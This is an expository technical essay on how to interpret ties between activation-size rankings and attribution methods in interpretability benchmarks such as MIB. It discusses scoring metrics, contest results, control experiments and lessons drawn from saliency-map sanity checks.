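A ranking by activation size can tie with an attribution method because both rank the right components highly, or because the test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one. The function-vector experiments on GPT-J don't show which explanation is correct, since two sets of ten heads with only four in common did almost equally well. A tie is easier to interpret when the benchmark also includes results for rankings that should fail.

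### How MIB scores a ranking

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a part for ranking methods, which Mueller and colleagues built from four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- school science questions from a set called ARC, which has an easy and a hard part

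The benchmark includes the multiple-choice and science questions because researchers had hardly studied these tasks, so nobody could have tuned a method to their circuits. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark leaves out combinations of model and task that make no sense to study, such as science questions for GPT-2 small, which gets only 3 per cent of them right.

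To test a circuit, MIB keeps the circuit's connections and patches all the others with their values on a contrasting prompt. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, joins the points with straight lines and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is perfect. A faithfulness of 1.5 instead of 1 raises CPR but worsens CMD.

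A useless ranking still scores above 0 on CPR. If faithfulness is 0 at every measured size up to half the model and 1 for the full model, the area under the line between the last two points is 0.25, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. The random rankings come close to this, with CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

MIB also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to identify indirect objects using a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model, the score is the AUC for ranking the circuit's connections above the others.

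The table gives CMD for four combinations of model and task, the average over all 11 combinations, and the AUC for the known circuit:

| Method | What it ranks | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard science, Llama | Average CMD | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | Connections | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
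| Attribution patching | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching | Connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | Connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, blending activations | Connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

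Information flow routes, which use each term's share of the residual stream, are the method in the table closest to a magnitude score. They beat random ranking on eight of the 11 combinations, but often only slightly. On indirect objects in Llama-3.1-8B, they did worse than random. A CMD above 0.75 requires faithfulness to fall below 0 or rise above 2 at some size, so some of these circuits either favoured the wrong answer or greatly exaggerated the right one.

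Rankings of connections also did far better than rankings of heads and MLP blocks. MIB measures a circuit's size by its connections, and adding a head adds all of its outgoing connections, so a ranking of whole heads reaches the size limit much faster. A magnitude score ranks components, so the fair comparison is with attribution patching on heads and blocks.

A tie between methods would mean little in two places in the table. On hard science questions, attribution patching on heads and blocks had a CMD of 0.69, barely better than random, so another method could match it without finding anything. On arithmetic, all three gradient-based rankings of connections scored 0.01 or less, so good methods would be almost impossible to tell apart.

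### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in the 2025 contest based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the rankings from three forms of attribution patching and a method that learns which connections it can remove. This raised average CPR on three combinations from 1.59 with integrated gradients alone to 1.83, but left CMD at 0.03. They also tried information flow routes but dropped them because the results were clearly weaker.

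Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the integrated-gradients scores but changed how they assembled a circuit from them. The usual procedure works backwards from the output and adds the highest-scoring connections one at a time. They replaced it with an exact search for the connected circuit with the highest total score, and discarded connections whose scores were unstable. In early experiments, the search found circuits with much higher total scores that were not much more faithful. This suggests that the sum of attribution scores is a poor predictor of how well a whole circuit works.

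The contest papers also report very different results for the same baseline. These are CPR figures for indirect object identification:

| Model | Integrated gradients, contest findings | Integrated gradients, Nikankin and colleagues | Their improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.63 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.20 | 5.62 | 5.45 |

For every model, the gap between the two baseline figures is larger than the gap between the baseline and the improved method. The choice of test set probably doesn't explain this, since Mondorf and colleagues give 1.89 and 1.85 for GPT-2 small on the private and public sets. They also could not reproduce the published baselines exactly. Anyone who enters a size ranking should therefore rerun the attribution method in the same code instead of copying its score from a paper.

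The leading entry in 2026 is Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution, which learns the scores by gradient descent. At each training step it picks a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts, and shifts the others towards their values on the contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to make the original answer more likely. Because one set of scores has to work at every size, the result is a single ranking.

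Matryoshka attribution has an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model's do. This is probably because the circuits leave out parts of the model that work against that answer.

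Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one size can make up for low values at others. The area also depends almost entirely on the largest of the ten sizes, even though they range from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

Suppose ranking P needs 1 per cent of the connections to reach a faithfulness of 1 and ranking Q needs 5 per cent, and each has a faithfulness of 0 below its own threshold and 1 above it. P's CPR is 0.993 and Q's is 0.965, a small difference given that Q needs a circuit five times as large. If Q's faithfulness is instead 1.1 when its circuit contains half the model, its CPR rises to 1.005, above P's.

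They therefore propose another score, compactness. It is based on the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer, which cannot exceed 1. An increase in circuit size from 1 to 2 per cent of the model has the same weight as an increase from 10 to 20 per cent. Matryoshka attribution has the highest CPR for every kind of unit they tested, including individual neurons. Its compactness is higher than that of integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly lower for others. Two other learning methods, which they trained for a single circuit size, had high CPR but lower compactness than activation times gradient.

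None of the results tables in the benchmark paper, the contest papers or the Matryoshka paper includes a ranking by plain activation size, and it's hard to predict how one would do. CPR's emphasis on large circuits would probably help, because size rankings work better when the circuit can include many components. Patching would hurt, because part of the circuit would be taken up by components with the same output on both prompts, and patching preserves those outputs even when the components are left out.

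### Four explanations for a tie

If a size ranking did tie with attribution patching on such a benchmark, there would be at least four possible explanations, and several could be true at once. Each predicts a different result in a control experiment:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test rewards components that matter for every task | Use a ranking from an unrelated task | The unrelated ranking does about as well |
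| The test rewards components with large constant outputs | Rank by deviation score | The deviation score does worse than size |
| The task is easy to locate | Draw random heads from the same layers | Random heads do about as well |
| The attribution scores are noisy | Repeat with other prompts and seeds, and with a more accurate method | The results vary widely, or the more accurate method beats both |
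| Size really tracks the computation | Plant a circuit in advance | Size ranks the planted parts near the top |

The rows on general importance and constant outputs describe two forms of the same explanation, but they need different controls. A head that reads the previous token may matter for every task even though its output varies from prompt to prompt. A neuron with a nearly constant activation may matter just as widely, but only the deviation score would rank it lower.

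### Components that matter for every task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, looked for heads that GPT-2 small uses across 12 tasks, including indirect object identification, verb agreement and naming a country's capital. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, uses paraphrases instead of contrasting prompts:

1. For each of 100 examples per task, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on five paraphrases, and average the results.
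2. Within each attention or MLP layer, find the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the squared size of these gradients across examples.
3. Score each head by how much its weights take part in those directions, multiplied by how well the layer's gradients agree between examples.

Nine heads, all in the first three layers, scored high on most tasks. The directions associated with these heads raised the correct answer's lead over a wrong one on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51. The directions for six heads specific to the indirect-object task raised the lead by 0.67 on that task and lowered it on the other 11. The directions for 22 random heads lowered it on 11 tasks.

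A ranking that put the nine general heads first could therefore score respectably on any of these tasks without identifying what is special about that task. The paper doesn't report how large these heads' outputs are, so it is unclear whether ranking by size would put them first.

The simplest check is to rank heads by activation size on one task and test the ranking on another. If a ranking from the verb agreement task preserves performance on the capitals task as well as a ranking from the capitals task itself, the score mostly reflects general importance. Researchers should run the same check on the attribution ranking, since always-on components can rank high by attribution too.

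The two tasks need to be unrelated. Arora and colleagues found that Matryoshka rankings for Llama-3.1-8B transferred well between subtraction, addition and calculations with months. All the rankings placed the same two heads near the top, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. Transfer between these similar tasks probably reflects a shared calculation, so it would be a mistake to dismiss those heads as useful for every task.

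The "Magnitude" baseline in *Beyond Patching* scores a head by the squared length of the gradient with respect to its weights, averaged over examples. It stayed close to random order and did not match spectral circuit analysis on any of the six tasks in the main comparison. A gradient for weights does grow with the activations that enter them, as in Ye's experiments, but it also depends on the size of the gradient arriving from later layers. Zhang and colleagues did not test a score based on activations alone, so their result is not evidence that activation size fails.

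### Random heads from the same layers

The typical size of a head's output differs between layers, so a size ranking tends to select many heads from some layers and few from others. Random selection spreads heads more evenly. A size ranking could beat random selection just because removing heads from the layers it selects most from does more damage.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* gives an example of how random controls can mislead. The researchers tested 17 models on sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". They identified repetition heads, which attend to words that occur several times, and novelty heads, which attend to the word that occurs only once. They then zeroed more and more heads, starting with those that best fitted one of the two descriptions, and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing heads in five random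 orders.

Novelty heads seemed almost irrelevant. Models that lost 30 per cent of their heads were on average 14 percentage points more accurate when the removed heads were novelty heads than when they were chosen at random. Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads.

The random sets had as many heads as the sets they were compared with, but a different distribution over layers. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-70B came closer to matching the layers. Zeroing 130 repetition heads, all in layers 16 to 35, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while zeroing 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers lowered it by 15 points, so the order reversed.

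The matching was imperfect because the researchers had to match 103 of the 130 novelty heads with heads from other layers, typically three layers away. The experiment also lacked a random set of 130 heads from those layers. Its random sets had only 25 heads each, because the researchers chose a size at which removing them would lower log-probability about as much as removing the repetition heads. The experiment therefore can't show whether novelty heads matter more than random heads in the same layers, but it shows that changing the layers can reverse a comparison.

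For a size ranking, the control would take the same number of random heads from each layer as the ranking selected there. If the ranking selects six heads from layer 20 and four from layer 30, every random set should do the same. Using more random sets makes it less likely that a ranking beats them all by chance. A ranking that is no better than chance has a one-in-four probability of beating three random sets, the number of random rankings Mueller and colleagues averaged, and a one-in-twenty probability of beating 19.

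The same problem affects the nine general heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues compared them with random sets of nine heads. All nine general heads are in the first three layers, so some of their apparent importance could come from their position, since every later layer can use their output. Random sets of nine heads from those three layers would be a better comparison.

### Noisy scores and small test sets

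An attribution method that makes large errors is easy to match. For example, attribution patching had almost no correlation with activation patching on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, so a size ranking that matched it there might still be much less accurate than the relevance patching method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. The best check is to include a more accurate attribution method in the comparison.

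This kind of error is more likely to cause ties for whole MLP blocks than for heads. Arora and colleagues compared their learned rankings with those from gradient-based methods on the benchmark's tasks. The methods that performed poorly clearly disagreed with Matryoshka attribution about MLP blocks, but not about heads. If a benchmark ranks both together, an attribution method that orders the heads well could still look weak because it misplaces a few large blocks.

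Scores also change with the prompts used to compute them. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed integrated gradients on ten resamples of the training data, drawn with replacement. Some connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others: 9.1 per cent in GPT-2 small on indirect objects, and 6.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions. Magnitude scores can't change sign, so their ranking may look more reliable, but as the perplexity tests by Eswar and colleagues showed, a very stable ranking can still be bad.

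Nikankin and colleagues used the samples to build a confidence interval for each connection:

interval = μ ± 1.96 · σ / √10

Here μ is the average score over the ten samples and σ is the standard deviation between them. The researchers discarded connections whose interval came too close to zero. This works as a filter, but the interval is too narrow to describe the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Each sample is as large as the original dataset, so σ already estimates that uncertainty. Dividing by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide, and adding more samples would narrow it further even with no new data.

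For example, if μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.15, the formula gives an interval from 0.11 to 0.29. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49, so the score could be negative on another set of prompts.

Small test sets also make the scores uncertain. MIB's public and private test sets for multiple-choice questions contain 50 prompts each, compared with 1,000 for indirect object identification. If a circuit is right on half of the prompts, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 · 0.5 / n), which is about 7 percentage points for 50 prompts and 1.6 for 1,000. The scores of two rankings could therefore differ by several points on the smaller set by chance.

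Because both rankings are tested on the same prompts, a better comparison is to resample the prompts many times and measure how much the difference between the two scores varies. Hard prompts lower both scores, so the difference usually varies less than either score does. If the interval for the difference runs from −10 to 10 points, the test is too small to detect a sizeable difference, so it doesn't show that the rankings are tied. Methods that involve random choices, such as Matryoshka attribution, also need several runs with different random seeds.

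### Circuits and text planted in advance

The most direct evidence that activation size tracks the computation would come from a model whose important components are already known. On MIB's model with a known circuit, information flow routes had an AUC of 0.71, level with integrated gradients on blended inputs and close to the 0.73 for attribution patching on connections. On the other 11 results, information flow routes did far worse than both methods.

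The table's other results for the known circuit are also hard to reconcile with the faithfulness results. Exact activation patching of each connection had an AUC of 0.28, worse than chance, but the best CMD of any method on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. Attribution patching had a higher AUC on the known circuit with each connection's average as the reference value (0.78) than with the contrasting prompt (0.73). On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the contrasting prompt was far better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29.

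Mueller and colleagues expected the contrasting prompt to score highest on faithfulness, because the test patches in values from the same kind of prompt. A high faithfulness score can therefore partly reflect a match between the ranking method and the test. Comparing against the known circuit removes this advantage, because that score depends only on which connections rank highest.

However, this result comes from one model and one task. The random rankings had an average AUC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths should not count for much. A model trained to contain a particular circuit may also differ from an ordinary one. If training left the unused parts with small outputs, for instance, ranking by size would find the circuit more easily than it would in GPT-2. A harder test would use several planted circuits, including some with small outputs and some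 in models whose unused parts have large outputs.

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) compares ways of finding the neurons that store a memorised passage, including an activation-based score, integrated gradients and methods adapted from pruning. It uses two benchmarks. INJ plants text in chosen neurons, so the researchers know which neurons a method should find. DEL uses text that the model memorised in ordinary training and tests whether removing the neurons a method selects makes the model forget it.

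The two benchmarks complement each other because they have different weaknesses. A method can score well on DEL by finding neurons whose removal damages the model in general, since a damaged model also fails to recite the passage. INJ avoids this problem, but planted text may be stored differently from text the model learned in ordinary training. If activation size did well on DEL and badly on INJ, general damage would be the likely reason. If it ranked the same on both, that explanation would be less convincing.

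*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a result in which removing the neurons that localisation methods found often also affected the model's memory of other passages. A localisation test should therefore report how much the removal damages memory of unrelated passages as well as the target. This is especially important for ranking by activation size, which often picked the same neurons for unrelated facts in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

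### Lessons from saliency maps

Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a method scores as important for a prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output, even though an edge detector uses neither the classifier nor its training data.

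A map that resembles an edge detector's output could still be right, because a classifier may use outlines. Adebayo and colleagues therefore added two tests. One replaces the trained model's weights with random values and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a new model on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original model's. The maps from Guided Backprop and its variants, which looked most like outlines, barely changed in either test.

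*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats these tests as a minimum requirement. A method that fails them gives too little information about the model, but passing them doesn't make a method accurate. The book also gives an example using gradient times input, the pixel version of activation times gradient. The outline of a bird stays visible as the model's layers are randomized one after another, because one of the two factors in the score is the image itself, which does not change.

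In the same test, randomising every layer after a head would leave its magnitude score unchanged, because the head's output depends only on the earlier layers and its own weights. The head's effect on the answer would change completely, and an attribution score would change through the gradient. So when a magnitude score succeeds, it must be because components with large outputs in trained models also tend to affect what later layers do.

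*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also criticised the randomisation tests, finding that their results depend on the images. The researchers built new images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, both ordinary gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random model. In images with a single object, a map of the outlines and a map of the important pixels may be nearly the same, so the test cannot tell them apart.

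Tasks for language models can have the same weakness. If nearly every component that is active on a short prompt contributes to the answer, a size ranking and a good attribution ranking will look alike. A prompt that requires two tasks, only one of which affects the scored token, would resemble the images with several objects, because components that serve the other task would have large outputs without affecting the score.

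*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduces remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. The retraining is needed because removing pixels can lower a classifier's accuracy just because it has never seen damaged images, much as ablation can put a language model in an unfamiliar state. Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each method and amount of deletion. If the new model's accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image did not.

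*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied this test to CIFAR-10, a set of small images. With rankings from integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and a third method, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. The original model may still have used those pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a retrained model can learn to use whichever of them remain. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every input in a redundant set is gone.

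*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the deleted pixels form the shape of a bird, that shape still suggests a bird, so an accurate ranking could look poor. Pruning experiments that retrain a language model after removing heads have a milder form of this problem, since the remaining heads can take over the work of the missing ones.

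*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test favours blurry maps regardless of how well they identify important pixels. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than one with a detailed map. When the researchers blurred the detailed map, its result became similar to the other two, even though blurring had added no information about the model.

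An equivalent experiment for heads would replace each head's score with the average score of its layer, breaking ties at random. If a ranking by activation size performed just as well on the benchmark after this change, its success would come from picking the right layers, not from differences between heads within a layer.
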